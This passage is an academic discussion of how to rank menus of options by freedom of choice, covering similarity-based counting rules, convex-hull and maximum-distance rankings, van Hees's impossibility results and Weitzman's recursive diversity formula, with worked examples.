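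Schmidt reports an earlier example of Shnayderman's in which two people may each spend an hour a day in a different pool. One pool is 20 metres long, 3 metres wide and 1.5 metres deep. The other is 20 metres long and 20 metres wide, but only 22.5 centimetres deep. Each holds 90 cubic metres of water, yet the deeper one seems to offer more freedom, presumably because a person can swim in it properly. We cannot explain from the measurements alone why swimming should matter more than splashing about over a wider area.

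In the interview with Costella, Carter concedes that his particular metric may need revising, perhaps because it does not fit common-sense comparisons. He is answering another critic, Robert Sugden, but the reply applies here too. Freedom could still require a value-free measure even if this one fails, but Carter would then need to offer a different one. It is hard to see how any purely physical measure could handle the computer example, because the large difference between watching a film and playing chess does not come from where the body moves.

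Cote better preserves what is right in Carter's position. Carter's redundancy argument works against measures on which a person is freer because her options are good, but not against those on which she is freer because her options are unlike one another. People can see that a car and a train differ in a way that matters without deciding which is better. Deciding which differences matter still takes a value judgement, as Shnayderman says, but it need not be about how valuable each option is.

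## Counting groups of similar options

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, proposed a simple way to make the ranking reflect a decision about which differences matter. They assume we already know whether any two options are similar. They then count groups of similar options instead of single options, so a red car and a blue car together count once.

### How the rule works

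The relation "is similar to" is reflexive, so every option is similar to itself. It is symmetric, so if the red car is similar to the blue car, the blue car is similar to the red one. Pattanaik and Xu do not assume that it is transitive. One option may be similar to a second, and the second to a third, although the first and third are not similar. The similarity is exogenous, meaning that it does not depend on the chooser's preferences.

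To score a menu, we divide it into as few groups as possible so that each option belongs to exactly one group and any two options in the same group are similar. This is always possible, since every option can form its own group. The score is the number of groups, and a menu with a higher score offers more freedom of choice.

Suppose that all cars are similar to each other and all trains are similar to each other, but no car is similar to a train. The menu {red car, blue car} forms a single group and scores 1. The menu {red car, train} needs two groups and scores 2, so the rule correctly ranks it as offering more freedom. A hundred shades of one car model score 1, while a car, a train and a bicycle score 3. The rule resolves both the substitution complaint and the padding complaint in this case. It also ranks a train and a car above two trains and above two cars, which no weighting of single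 options could do.

Bossert and colleagues ask whether several new blue trains would make Atlanta's transport more diverse. If all trains are similar, the counting rule implies that new trains add no diversity, however many the city buys. For the same reason, a blue car adds nothing to a red one, so the rule violates strict monotonicity. Chiodo's students would not have accepted this result, since they agreed that two black pens gave more choice than one.

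### The axioms behind the rule

Pattanaik and Xu proved that, when the number of possible options is finite, only this rule gives a reflexive and transitive ranking that satisfies three axioms. One is no-choice indifference, which they kept unchanged from their 1990 paper.

A new monotonicity axiom replaces strict monotonicity. It applies to menus whose options are all similar to one another. Adding an option that is similar to all of them leaves freedom unchanged, while adding one that is dissimilar to at least one of them increases freedom. A second car that differs only in colour therefore no longer increases freedom.

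Composition consistency replaces independence. Suppose A offers at least as much freedom as B. We add to A a group C of new options that are all similar to each other, and add another such group D to B, where C offers at least as much freedom as D. If A with C offers more freedom than A alone, then A with C must offer at least as much freedom as B with D, and strictly more if A offered strictly more than B. Bossert and colleagues describe the axiom as a weaker version of one that Sen proposed in 1991.

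When C and D are the same single option, composition consistency becomes a limited form of independence. Adding the option to both menus preserves their order, but only if the option adds a new group to the menu that was at least as good. This condition prevents the unwanted tie in the example of the cars and the train. The red car adds a new group to {train}, so {train, red car} must offer at least as much freedom as {blue car, red car}. The reverse would have to follow from {blue car} ≽ {train}, but the axiom does not apply there because the red car adds no new group to {blue car}.

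The other two axioms are enough to show that the menu with the train is strictly better:

1. The two cars are similar, so {blue car, red car} ~ {blue car}.
2. By no-choice indifference, {blue car} ~ {train}.
3. The train and the red car are dissimilar, so {train, red car} ≻ {train}.
4. By transitivity, {train, red car} ≻ {blue car, red car}.

The same reasoning extends to all menus. A group of mutually similar options offers as much freedom as any one of its members, because we can start with that member and add the others one at a time without increasing freedom. No-choice indifference then implies that all such groups offer equal freedom.

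Suppose two menus each need three groups. We start with one group from each, then add the second group to each, then the third. Each addition raises the score, since otherwise the menu could be divided into fewer groups. Composition consistency therefore applies in both directions and preserves the tie, so menus with equal scores offer equal freedom.

The last step is to show that a higher score means more freedom. A menu that needs two groups must contain two dissimilar options. Those two options also score 2, so they offer as much freedom as the whole menu, and they offer more than either option alone. A menu that scores 2 therefore offers more freedom than one that scores 1. Adding another group to each menu shows the same for scores of 3 and 2, and so on.

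The theorem is a weaker argument for its rule than it might seem from the axioms, because the proviso in composition consistency refers to the smallest number of groups, the score that the theorem is supposed to justify. Someone who doubts that this number measures freedom has little reason to make an axiom's application depend on it. The 1990 axioms, by contrast, did not mention the number of options, so it was surprising that they led to counting.

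*On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (Lahiri, 2001) derives the rule from a different set of axioms: no-choice indifference, plus strong monotonicity and weak composition, both defined relative to the similarity relation. Sen would object to both sets of axioms, since each includes no-choice indifference.

### A row of paint shades

Many options do not fall neatly into groups the way cars and trains do. According to Nehring and Puppe, yes-or-no similarity relations are non-transitive in almost all interesting cases. On a paint chart that runs from pale grey to dark grey, for example, each shade is similar to the ones next to it but not to those further along, because the small differences add up.

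Suppose first that the chart has only three shades. Pale is similar to medium and medium is similar to dark, but pale is not similar to dark. Bossert and colleagues work through an abstract example with this structure, which gives the following scores.

| Menu | Smallest grouping | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | One group | 1 |
| Pale, medium | One group | 1 |
| Medium, dark | One group | 1 |
| Pale, dark | Each shade alone | 2 |
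| Pale, medium, dark | Medium with either pale or dark | 2 |

Under the rule, all three shades together score no higher than pale and dark alone. A defender of the rule could say that someone who wants medium grey can always take something close to it. That may be good enough for painting a garage wall, but the third shade surely adds a little freedom of choice.

The grouping is also arbitrary, because medium can go with pale or with dark. The score is 2 either way, but we cannot treat the groups as the "real" options on the menu. Suppose a shop puts pale and medium in one group and dark in another, and stocks only one shade from each group. If it keeps pale and dark, the score is still 2. If it keeps medium and dark, the score falls to 1, because those two shades can form a single group.

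A more serious problem is that an option can add more to a larger menu than to a smaller one contained in it, which violates submodularity. Adding pale to a menu with only medium leaves the score at 1, but adding it to a menu with medium and dark raises the score from 1 to 2, even though both menus already include medium, its near-duplicate. The rule was supposed to make an option count for less when a similar one is already available, but it does not do so consistently.

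None of this happens when similarity is transitive. The groups are then unique, any member can represent its group, and an option adds 1 if its group is new to the menu and 0 if it is not. But if every shade on the paint chart is similar to the next, transitivity makes the palest shade similar to the darkest. To avoid that, we would have to declare some pair of neighbouring shades dissimilar.

Padding a menu with similar options can still raise its score. If a menu has a hundred shades and only neighbouring shades are similar, no group can hold more than two, so the menu scores 50, while a car, a train and a bicycle score 3. The rule counted a hundred shades of car as one group only because we assumed that all of them were similar to one another. If the cars run from white to black and only neighbouring shades are similar, they also score 50.

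Still, this method limits how far adding similar options can raise the score, which plain counting does not. For example, say the shades are numbered from 1 to 100, and two shades are similar when their numbers differ by at most one. If the manufacturer adds a new shade halfway between each pair of neighbours, there are 199 shades. Groups can now hold three shades, so the score rises to 67. The score can never exceed 99, however many shades the manufacturer adds within this range, because 99 intervals of length one cover it. But 99 is still far too high when a car, a train and a bicycle together score only 3.

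### Similarity without degrees

The paint chart goes wrong partly because the similarity relation has no degrees. Shades 1 and 3 are dissimilar, and so are a car and a train, but the rule treats both differences the same even though the second is greater. This is Van Hees's main objection. A red bus has far more in common with a blue train than red wine does. Yet if no two of these options are similar, {blue train, red bus} and {blue train, red wine} both score 2, so the rule ranks them as equally free. In general, when no two options on the menus are similar, each option is its own group and the rule is the same as the counting rule.

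Declaring the train and the bus similar would break this tie, but it would also be wrong. The menu {blue train, red bus} would then score 1, the same as the train alone, even though a traveller who can take a bus is better placed when the train drivers go on strike. Whatever relation we choose, a menu of two options can score only 1 or 2. We need at least three levels to say that a second car adds very little to a car, a bus adds more to a train, and a glass of wine adds more still.

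The lack of degrees of similarity also affects options that really are alike. Bossert and colleagues discuss the extinction of a language that is a dialect of several surviving ones. They think this reduces cultural diversity much less than the loss of a language with no close relatives. If the dialects are all similar, however, the rule implies that losing one does not reduce diversity at all. They acknowledge that two levels of similarity may not be enough. One possibility is to replace the yes-or-no relation with numerical distances.

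Bavetta and Del Seta (2001), in *Constraints and the Measurement of Freedom of Choice*, instead use rough sets, a mathematical tool for describing a set when the available information does not distinguish all of its members. The standard version divides all possible options into classes whose members look the same on that information, then describes a menu by two approximations. The lower approximation contains every option whose whole class is on the menu, and the upper approximation contains every option whose class has at least one member on the menu.

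For example, suppose the possible options are a red car, a blue car, a green train and a yellow train, and we can tell only whether an option is a car or a train. Take the menu {red car, blue car, green train}. Its lower approximation contains the two cars, because both are on the menu. Its upper approximation contains all four options, because the menu has at least one car and at least one train.

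Bavetta and Del Seta propose two rankings based on approximations of menus. Van Hees notes that these rankings take into account whether options differ but not how much, so they share the limitation of Pattanaik and Xu's rule. Two options are either in the same class or in different ones, so a bus and a glass of wine are both just outside the class of trains. Standard rough sets do not help with the paint chart either. Their classes cannot overlap, so if neighbouring shades always belong to the same class, all hundred shades do.

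### Who decides what is similar

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem holds for any similarity relation, even an implausible one. If someone treats cars and trains as similar but red cars and blue cars as dissimilar, the rule ranks a choice between the two cars above a choice between a car and a train. Whether the rule gives sensible rankings therefore depends on how the similarity relation is chosen.

Bossert and colleagues suggest that similarity is a matter of objective judgement or social norms, not of each person's opinion. For example, we can call two political parties similar if their policies on taxes, education, the environment and defence differ very little. This procedure is sensible, but somebody has to choose the issues and decide how small the differences must be. A voter who cares only about whaling may see a large difference between two parties that count as similar under this procedure.

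The rule also applies the same similarity relation to everyone. The commuter does not mind which colour of car she drives, but the football fan, who may be choosing between the same two cars, minds very much. If we classify the cars as similar, the rule leaves out a choice that matters to the fan. If we classify them as dissimilar, it counts the commuter's second colour of car as much as a train. We could use one relation for the commuter and another for the fan, but the axioms don't justify comparing scores that come from different relations.

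A rule can use an outside similarity relation and still take account of the chooser's preferences. Lauwers, Potoms and Vázquez (2017) discuss one that ranks menus first by indirect utility and then by the number of options similar to the best one. It breaks any remaining ties by the utilities of representatives of lower similarity classes. But the preferences in this rule do not determine which options are similar, so the fan and the commuter would still disagree about the relation.

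The choice of similarity relation can also be political. Suppose a government classifies two churches as similar and then closes one of them. Its citizens' religious options still get the same score, so the official measure shows no loss of freedom. Members of the closed church would disagree, and a plain count of options would record their loss. Garnett (2016), in *Value neutrality and the ranking of opportunity sets*, argues that liberals who want to remain neutral between values should keep a "pure cardinality component" in their rankings, so that the number of options always plays some part. Pattanaik and Xu's rule has no such component, but we could add one by using the number of options to break ties between menus with the same number of groups. Closing the church would then count as a loss, but discontinuing one shade of grey car would count as a loss too.

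The best argument for a yes-or-no relation is that it requires little information. Ten options make 45 pairs, and each pair needs only a yes or a no. Nehring and Puppe call the rule "very parsimonious" in this respect, although they also think this limits its use. More precise information may not exist. Bervoets and Gravel think most biologists would see a bigger difference between a chimpanzee and a bee than between a trout and a salmon, but would probably not agree that the first difference is exactly twice as big.

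That is a good reason to be wary of exact numbers, but it does not favour a yes-or-no relation. The biologists agree about which pair is more dissimilar, but this does not mean they agree about whether a trout and a salmon are similar. Two biologists could rank every pair of species in the same order and still disagree about how alike two species must be to count as similar, and the rule can't be applied until they settle this. So a yes-or-no relation can be harder to agree on than a ranking of pairs, even though it contains less information.

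The disagreement over the cut-off does little harm when menus have only two options. If both biologists order the pairs by similarity in the same way, moving the cut-off can turn a strict ranking of two menus into a tie but can never reverse it. Larger menus can switch places, as when a menu of a hundred greys is compared with a menu of a car and a train. If only neighbouring shades count as similar, the greys offer far more freedom. If the cut-off is loose enough to make all the greys similar, but not the car and the train, the car and the train offer more.

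## Ranking menus by the distances between options

If we know how dissimilar any two options are, we don't need the cut-off that a yes-or-no relation requires. Dowden (2011), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, separates judging how different two things are from turning those judgements about pairs into a score for a larger set. The second task is surprisingly hard, and people could agree about every pair and still not know how to do it.

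### The range of a menu

Klemisch-Ahlert treats options as points in a space whose dimensions are measurable features, such as price and journey time. She compares menus by their convex hulls. A menu's convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Under her key axiom, convex hull monotonicity, a new option increases freedom if it lies outside the menu's hull and leaves freedom unchanged if it lies inside. Under two other axioms, freedom stays the same if we shift every option by the same amount or reflect the whole menu along one dimension. Menu A then offers at least as much freedom as B if some series of shifts and reflections makes B's hull fit inside A's. She proved that, for menus whose hulls can be compared in this way, no other reflexive and transitive ranking satisfies the three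 axioms. The axioms imply no-choice indifference, because a shift can move any single option onto any other.

She gives three reasons for ignoring options inside the hull. A person who chooses many times can achieve an in-between result on average. A group whose members each choose once can do the same, and a person who lets a lottery decide can achieve it in expectation.

The ranking works well for cars and trains on a single scale. If the blue car is at 0, the red car at 1 and the train at 10, the two cars span a length of 1, while the red car and the train span 9, so the menu with the train offers more freedom. A menu of a hundred cars in shades from blue to red still spans only 1. The second colour adds a little freedom here, but it added none when we counted groups.

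With more dimensions, the ranking cannot compare the two menus in the original example. Suppose that colour is one dimension and speed is another. The hull of a two-option menu is the line between the options, and one line can fit inside another only if they run in the same direction. The line between the two cars runs along the colour dimension, but the line from the red car to the train also runs along the speed dimension, so neither fits inside the other, however long they are. Rotating the lines would allow a comparison, but Klemisch-Ahlert does not allow rotations in general, because some dimensions may matter more to freedom than others and the result would depend on their scales.

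Assigning each menu a single number avoids this gap. In *On Measuring Freedom*, Rosenbaum (2000) understands freedom as the range of actions open to a person. According to van Hees, the resulting rule makes a menu's freedom depend on the largest distance between any two of its options. A new option therefore increases freedom only if it is further from some existing option than any two existing options are from each other.

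Rosenbaum's rule can compare any two menus, but it ignores even more information than Klemisch-Ahlert's convex-hull ranking does. Suppose a car, a train and a bicycle are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Adding the bicycle to a menu of the car and the train increases freedom on Klemisch-Ahlert's ranking, because the bicycle lies outside the line between them. The largest distance between options stays the same, so on Rosenbaum's rule all three offer no more freedom than the car and the train alone.

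### Comparing the most dissimilar pairs

Bervoets and Gravel arrive at a similar rule with much less information. They need only an ordering of pairs by how much the options differ, such as the judgement that walking differs more from taking a train than cycling does from driving, without specifying how much more. Their "maxi-max" rule ranks menus by the most dissimilar pair of options on each. They present it mainly as a measure of diversity, but suggest it could also rank menus by freedom of choice.

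They prove that this is the only transitive ranking that satisfies three axioms:

- Menus of two options rank in the same order as the dissimilarity of their pairs. The axiom also covers pairs made of one option and itself, which gives no-choice indifference.
- A menu offers at least as much diversity as any menu it contains.
- Suppose B, C and D have no options in common, and A is at least as diverse as B and C together, B and D together, and C and D together. Then A is at least as diverse as all three together. The same holds with "more diverse" in place of "at least as diverse".

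Their own example uses four ways of travelling between two cities. The table lists the six pairs from most to least dissimilar, along with the menus whose rank each pair determines.

| Rank | Most dissimilar pair | Menus at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foot, train | {foot, train}, {car, foot, train}, {bike, foot, train}, all four |
| 2 | Car, foot | {car, foot}, {bike, car, foot} |
| 3 | Bike, train | {bike, train}, {bike, car, train} |
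| 4 | Bike, car | {bike, car} |
| 5 | Car, train | {car, train} |
| 6 | Bike, foot | {bike, foot} |

Bervoets and Gravel think some of these results are reasonable, such as ranking {foot, train} above {bike, car, train}, since no two options on the longer menu differ as much as walking and taking the train. But they admit it is counterintuitive that {foot, train} also ties with the menu of all four modes. A traveller with all four could lose her bike and car without any reduction in her freedom on this measure.

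The third axiom causes the tie. {Foot, train} is at least as diverse as {foot, car}, {foot, train} and {car, train}, so by the axiom it is at least as diverse as {foot, car, train}. The same reasoning applies when the bike is added. The axiom stops several small differences from adding up to a large one. Suppose the difference is 7 between foot and train, 5 between foot and car, 4 between bike and car, and 2 between foot and bike. {Foot, train} scores 7, more than any one pair from {foot, bike, car}. But the three pairs on that menu total 11, so someone who adds up differences would rank {foot, bike, car} higher. Bervoets and Gravel use a similar example to show that adding up differences can violate the axiom.

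### Opinions between the extremes

All three rankings share this fault when options lie on a single scale, because they then depend only on the two most extreme options in the menu. Van Hees illustrates this with a case in which political opinions lie on a scale from left to right. In one country people may express only the two most extreme opinions, while in another they may also express many opinions in between. The convex hull and the largest distance are the same in both countries, so the rankings based on them imply that the two countries' citizens have equal freedom of speech.

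Rosenbaum acknowledges the problem, according to van Hees, and considers whether a measure should also take account of the number of options. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts the result. She argues that freedom of expression depends mainly on the extreme opinions people may express, and that permitting moderate ones as well "does not enlarge the freedom of choice granted by this right". For freedom of movement, however, she thinks the boundary of the region matters most but admits that the number of places a person can go also has some influence.

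The state in the example forbids moderate opinions, so most people there would be unable to say what they think. Her verdict on speech may seem plausible because a state that tolerates extremists will usually tolerate moderates too, but in such a state the moderate opinions are already on the menu.

Klemisch-Ahlert's reasons for ignoring options inside the hull do not help either. Someone who gives a far-left speech on Monday and a far-right speech on Tuesday has not expressed a moderate opinion on average, and neither has someone who tosses a coin to decide which speech to give. Klemisch-Ahlert concedes that her approach makes the single decision somewhat less important. But a menu lists the options for a single decision, and a centrist who wants to speak today needs the menu to include a centrist opinion.

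Van Hees adds that in many Western countries, people may express any opinion except those on the extreme right. He notes that both rankings give these people less freedom of speech than people who may express only the two extremes, which is even harder to accept.

An obvious repair is to break ties using the options between the extremes. Bervoets and Gravel describe a lexicographic version of their rule, which compares the most dissimilar pair on each menu, then the second most dissimilar pair if those tie, and so on. The menu of all four ways of travelling now ranks above {foot, train}, and the country that permits moderate opinions ranks above the one that permits only extremes. Klemisch-Ahlert's combination of the two criteria, which compares the hulls first and then the number of options, has the same effect.

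Neither version can deal with the ban on far-right speech, because the first comparison decides the ranking before moderate opinions are taken into account. Bervoets and Gravel say that the most dissimilar pair keeps a "veto power". A large menu always ranks below a menu of just two options if those two differ even slightly more than any two options in the large menu.

The lexicographic rule is also open to the original objection. Suppose a traveller can walk or take a green train, and we can add either a yellow train or a bike. If we add the yellow train, the second most dissimilar pair is walking and the yellow train, which differ about as much as walking and the green train. If we add the bike, the second most dissimilar pair is the bike and the green train, which differ less. The rule therefore ranks adding a nearly identical train above adding a bike.

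A better rule would weigh the number of differences against their size, which requires more than an ordering of pairs. Nehring and Puppe point out that we cannot tell from such an ordering whether several medium differences outweigh one large one. We would need numerical distances, or what Bossert and colleagues call a ratio scale, on which it makes sense to say that one distance is more than twice another. Klemisch-Ahlert doubts that any general rule could make such trade-offs, and thinks they would have to be justified by the particular choice at hand.

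### Making independence depend on distance

Van Hees takes numerical distances as given and returns to the axiom that caused the trouble with the cars. Instead of dropping independence, he makes it depend on how far the new option is from each menu. His restricted independence has two parts, both for an option x that is on neither A nor B:

- If A ~ B, then A with x offers at least as much freedom as B with x exactly when x is at least as far from A as from B.
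- If A ≻ B and x is at least as far from A as from B, then A with x offers more freedom than B with x.

This gives the right answer about the cars. The menus {train} and {blue car} tie, and the red car is further from the train than from the blue car, so {train, red car} ranks above {blue car, red car}.

The axiom refers to the distance between an option and a whole menu, but so far we have only distances between single options. The most familiar solution is to take the distance to the nearest option on the menu. Van Hees proves that no ranking can then satisfy both restricted independence and no-choice indifference if there are four evenly spaced options on a line. Holidays in Greece of one, two, three and four weeks are an example. Writing each holiday as its number of weeks, the proof runs as follows:

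1. By no-choice indifference, {1} ~ {4}.
2. Add 3 to both menus. It is two weeks from 1 but only one week from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
3. Add 2 to both. Its nearest neighbour is one week away on either menu, so the order stays the same: {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
4. Start again from {1} ~ {4}, but this time add 2 first. It is one week from 1 and two weeks from 4, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}.
5. Add 3 to both. Its nearest neighbour is again one week away on either menu, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

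Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The proof does not assume that the ranking is transitive or that it can compare every pair of menus.

Intuitively, the two final menus should tie, since each contains three holidays whose lengths are a week apart. The mistake happens in lines 3 and 5. In line 3, the two-week holiday fills the gap in {1, 3} but extends the range of {3, 4}, so it surely adds more to the second menu. But its distance from the nearest option is one week in both cases, so using that distance preserves the first menu's lead, which should have disappeared.

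Giving up no-choice indifference does not solve the problem, because transitivity and another axiom Van Hees uses are alone enough for a contradiction when distance is measured to the nearest option. This axiom, used earlier to show what counting implies about similarity, ranks additions to a single menu by their distance from it. Options 2 and 3 are equally far from {1, 4}, so {1, 2, 4} ~ {1, 3, 4}. Option 1 is farther than 2 from {3, 4}, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. Transitivity then gives {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But 1 and 3 are equally far from {2, 4}, so the axiom also requires {1, 2, 4} ~ {2, 3, 4}.

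### Other distances from a menu

Using the furthest option instead of the nearest leads to the same kind of contradiction. If we start from {2} ~ {3} and add 1 and then 4, {1, 3, 4} ranks above {1, 2, 4}. If we add 4 and then 1, the order is reversed. In each case, the first addition ranks one menu above the other, and the second doesn't change that ranking because the added option is three weeks from its furthest neighbour on both menus.

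Van Hees next tries a weighted mixture of the nearest and furthest distances. This has some appeal, since an option close to one item on a menu may still be very far from another. To show that it fails, he uses five evenly spaced options and a stronger axiom, which also covers adding different options to the two menus. Adding options in one order makes {1, 2, 4, 5} tie with {1, 2, 3, 5}, while adding them in another makes {1, 2, 4, 5} better. The mixture still ignores every option that is neither nearest nor furthest.

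So van Hees considers distances that depend on every option on the menu. He takes them from the philosophy of science, where they measure how far a theory is from the truth. One is the average distance from the new option to those on the menu, and another is the sum of those distances.

Adding up the distances between all pairs of options on each menu gives a consistent ranking, in which the menu with the larger total offers more freedom. This ranking satisfies every axiom discussed so far in van Hees's paper, including restricted independence. Unfortunately, it also counts near-duplicates as adding a great deal of freedom.

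Suppose a menu has holidays of 7 and 21 days, and we can add one of 14 days or one of 22 days. The 14-day holiday is 7 days from each of the others, so it adds 14 to the total distance. The 22-day holiday is 1 day from the longer one and 15 days from the shorter one, so it adds 16. By this measure, a holiday almost identical to an existing option adds more freedom than one halfway between the two. This is because the 21-day and 22-day holidays are both far from the 7-day one, so nearly the same distance is counted twice.

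The padding complaint also applies to adding up the distances between options, because many near-identical options can outscore a few very different ones. A hundred cars in different shades make 4,950 pairs, so if the cars in each pair are only 0.01 apart, the total is 49.5. A car, a train and a bicycle make three pairs, so if each pair is 10 apart, the total is 30.

Van Hees therefore adds an axiom he calls insensitivity to small differences. It sets two thresholds and requires that an option within the smaller threshold of something on the menu add no more freedom than an option at least the larger threshold away from everything on it. With thresholds of a day and a week, the 14-day holiday must add at least as much as the 22-day one. But the 22-day holiday has the larger summed distance, so the axiom about additions to a single menu requires it to add strictly more, and no ranking can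 satisfy both axioms. The average distance has the same problem, since it divides both sums by the number of options on the menu.

Giving extra weight to the nearest distance avoids the contradiction in some cases but not all. If we add the nearest distance to the sum, the 14-day holiday scores 7 + 14 = 21 and the 22-day holiday scores 1 + 16 = 17, so the 14-day holiday correctly ranks higher. But if the menu is one, two, four and five weeks, a three-week holiday scores 7 + 42 = 49 and a holiday of five weeks and a day scores 1 + 60 = 61, which is the wrong order. Giving the nearest distance more than three times the weight of the sum would correct this case. Van Hees proves, however, that for any fixed weights the contradiction returns when the row of options is long enough.

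### What the impossibility results leave open

The results rule out the natural plan of choosing a simple formula for the distance between an option and a menu and putting it into the independence axiom. They don't rule out every ranking that responds to distance, for three reasons.

Van Hees's proofs need evenly spaced options on a line. The example of the two cars and the train has none, because no option lies between the other two. If the cars are 1 apart and the train is 10 from each, we can score a menu by taking its options one at a time and adding each new option's distance to the nearest one already taken. The total is the same in any order. Nehring and Puppe explain that this works exactly when the two largest distances among any three options are always equal. That is true of options that fall into neat groups within larger groups, but not of holidays, prices or political opinions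 on a scale. They take van Hees's results as further evidence of a basic difficulty in deriving diversity from distances between pairs.

The results also depend on fixing the distance formula in advance. If we already had a satisfactory numerical measure of freedom, we could define the distance between an option and a menu as the freedom that the option adds. Restricted independence would then hold automatically, but the definition would be circular, because we would need to know how much freedom an option adds before we could say how far it was from the menu.

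Finally, weakening the independence axiom may avoid the contradiction. Van Hees notes that Bossert and colleagues weaken it while keeping the nearest-option distance, and arrive at a measure proposed by the economist Martin Weitzman. Van Hees sees his own results as support for that work and for Nehring and Puppe's approach, which values the attributes of options.

Dowden gives a different measure that is consistent and treats near-duplicates sensibly. It has to satisfy four conditions:

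- Any new option increases diversity, while an exact copy does not.
- Diversity increases when the distances between options increase.
- Small changes in distance make only small changes to diversity.
- The units of distance do not affect the ranking.

The summed distance does not meet the third condition, which together with the first means that an option very close to an existing one can add only a little. For three options, one of Dowden's measures is the largest distance plus the harmonic mean of all three, which is small whenever one of the distances is small. Holidays of 7, 14 and 21 days score 14 + 8.4 = 22.4, while holidays of 7, 21 and 22 days score about 15 + 2.6 = 17.6, so the halfway option is now worth more than the near-duplicate. If all options on a menu are a distance of 1 apart, the score is the number of options minus one, so the measure agrees with counting in the case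 where counting makes sense.

Even this measure gives some odd results. Suppose two options are 1 apart. Adding a third that is 1 from each gives the menu a score of 2, but adding one that is 0.5 from the first and 1.5 from the second gives about 2.3. Dowden thinks the menu with the evenly placed option should score higher when the total distance is the same, and adjusts the measure for three options so that it does. But extending this preference to larger menus in what seems the natural way contradicts the first three conditions. Dowden's proof adds exact copies of an option to the menus, which should make no difference but changes which distances count as even.

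When all options lie on one scale, Enflo (2022), in *Measuring one-dimensional diversity*, adds up a root of each gap between neighbouring options, so that a gap twice as wide counts for less than twice as much. This rewards a wide range, a large number of options and even spacing. Suppose we use square roots and place five political opinions at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, from far left to far right. The two extremes alone score √100 = 10. The first four opinions score 3 × √25 = 15, so by this measure a country that forbids only the far right offers more freedom of speech than one that permits only the extremes. Permitting all five opinions scores 20.

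Padding a menu with similar options can still raise this score without limit. A hundred centrist opinions spread evenly from 45 to 55 score about 31, well above the score for the five opinions that cover the whole scale. A root closer to the gap itself would put these two menus in the right order, but for any fixed root, enough opinions packed between 45 and 55 would still outscore the five.

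## Adding up what each option contributes

Suppose a red car and a blue car are 0.1 apart, and each is 1 from a train. A traveller who has the red car gains little from the blue one and much more from the train. One way to reflect this is to build a menu one option at a time and credit each new option only with what the menu lacked before.

### Weitzman's recursive formula

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds the diversity of a whole set out of the distances between pairs. Write V(A) for the diversity of menu A, A∖x for the menu without option x, and d(x, A∖x) for the distance from x to the nearest other option. A menu with one option has V = 0. For larger menus,

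V(A) = max { V(A∖x) + d(x, A∖x) },

where the maximum is over all the options x on the menu. In other words, we remove an option, score what is left, and add the distance from the removed option to its nearest neighbour. We try this with every option and keep the highest total.

- {red car, blue car} scores 0 + 0.1 = 0.1.
- {red car, train} scores 0 + 1 = 1.
- All three score 1.1. Removing the blue car leaves a menu worth 1 and adds 0.1, while removing the train leaves a menu worth 0.1 and adds 1.

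The order of removal doesn't matter here because the options fall into neat groups. When it does matter, the formula uses the order that gives the highest score. A set of holidays lasting 7, 14 and 21 days scores 21, while a set lasting 7, 21 and 22 days scores 16, so a holiday halfway between two others adds more than a near-duplicate does. Adding up the distances between all pairs ranks the two sets the wrong way round.

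With three options, the score is always the smallest distance plus the largest, and Dowden objects that the middle distance has no effect. In his example, two options are 21 apart and a third is 9 from one of them. The score is 30 for two different positions of the third option, although one position is further from the remaining option and so seems to offer slightly more diversity.

Nehring and Puppe point to a worse fault. An option can add more to a larger menu than to a smaller one, which violates submodularity. For example, adding a one-week holiday to a menu with only a two-week holiday raises the score from 0 to 1, but adding it to a menu with a two-week and a three-week holiday raises the score from 1 to 3.

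The padding complaint also applies to this formula, but how serious it is depends on how the colours are related. If every pair of car colours is 0.1 apart, each new colour adds 0.1, so eleven colours score the same as a car and a train, and twelve score more. But if the colours form a spectrum only 0.1 long, later shades must fall between earlier ones and add less and less. A hundred shades then score at most 0.52, about half as much as a car and a train.

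### Axioms for adding distances

In *The Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001) look for axioms behind this way of scoring. They use a fixed procedure instead of searching for the best order. We find the option closest to another on the menu, record that distance, remove the option and repeat. Two options are always tied for closest, since each is the other's neighbour, so we remove the one whose next neighbour is closer. If they are still tied, we compare the neighbours after that, and so on. The score is the sum of the recorded distances. For the two cars and the train, we record 0.1 when we remove a car and 1 when we remove one of the remaining two options, for a total of 1.1 again.

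They prove that only this procedure gives a reflexive, transitive and complete ranking that satisfies three axioms:

- Simple monotonicity: menus of one or two options rank by the distance between their options, which is zero if there is only one.
- Independence: adding x to A and y to B leaves their ranking unchanged if x is as far from A as y is from B, and if the procedure would remove x and y first from the enlarged menus.
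- Link indifference: suppose c is no further from a or from b than they are from each other. Then {a, b, c} ties with any pair whose distance equals the distance between a and b plus the distance from c to the nearer of them.

This independence axiom is much weaker than Pattanaik and Xu's original one. It does not apply when we add a red car to {train} and to {blue car}, because the red car's distance from the train is 1 and its distance from the blue car is only 0.1. The ranking follows from simple monotonicity instead, which places {train, red car} above {blue car, red car}.

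The condition about removal avoids van Hees's contradiction. He added a two-week holiday to the menus {1, 3} and {3, 4}, where the numbers are weeks, and assumed that the first menu would keep its lead. But the procedure removes the two-week holiday first from {1, 2, 3} and the three-week holiday first from {2, 3, 4}. The axiom therefore does not preserve the lead, and the two menus tie with a score of 3 each, as they should.

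Link indifference is harder to accept. It implies that the two cars and the train offer the same diversity as two options that are 1.1 apart, so a small difference and a large one can be added together. Without this axiom, Bossert and colleagues can show only that menus with the same list of recorded distances tie, and that a longer list ranks above a shorter one when it begins with the same distances. These results don't determine how many differences of 0.1 are worth one difference of 1. Anyone who thinks that no number of car colours could be worth a train will reject link indifference, and therefore also reject adding up the distances.

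The theorem also requires that, for any two lengths, there are three options where the smallest distance between any two is the shorter length and the largest is the longer length. Two cars and a train don't meet this condition, so the theorem applies to the example only if we imagine a great many other options.

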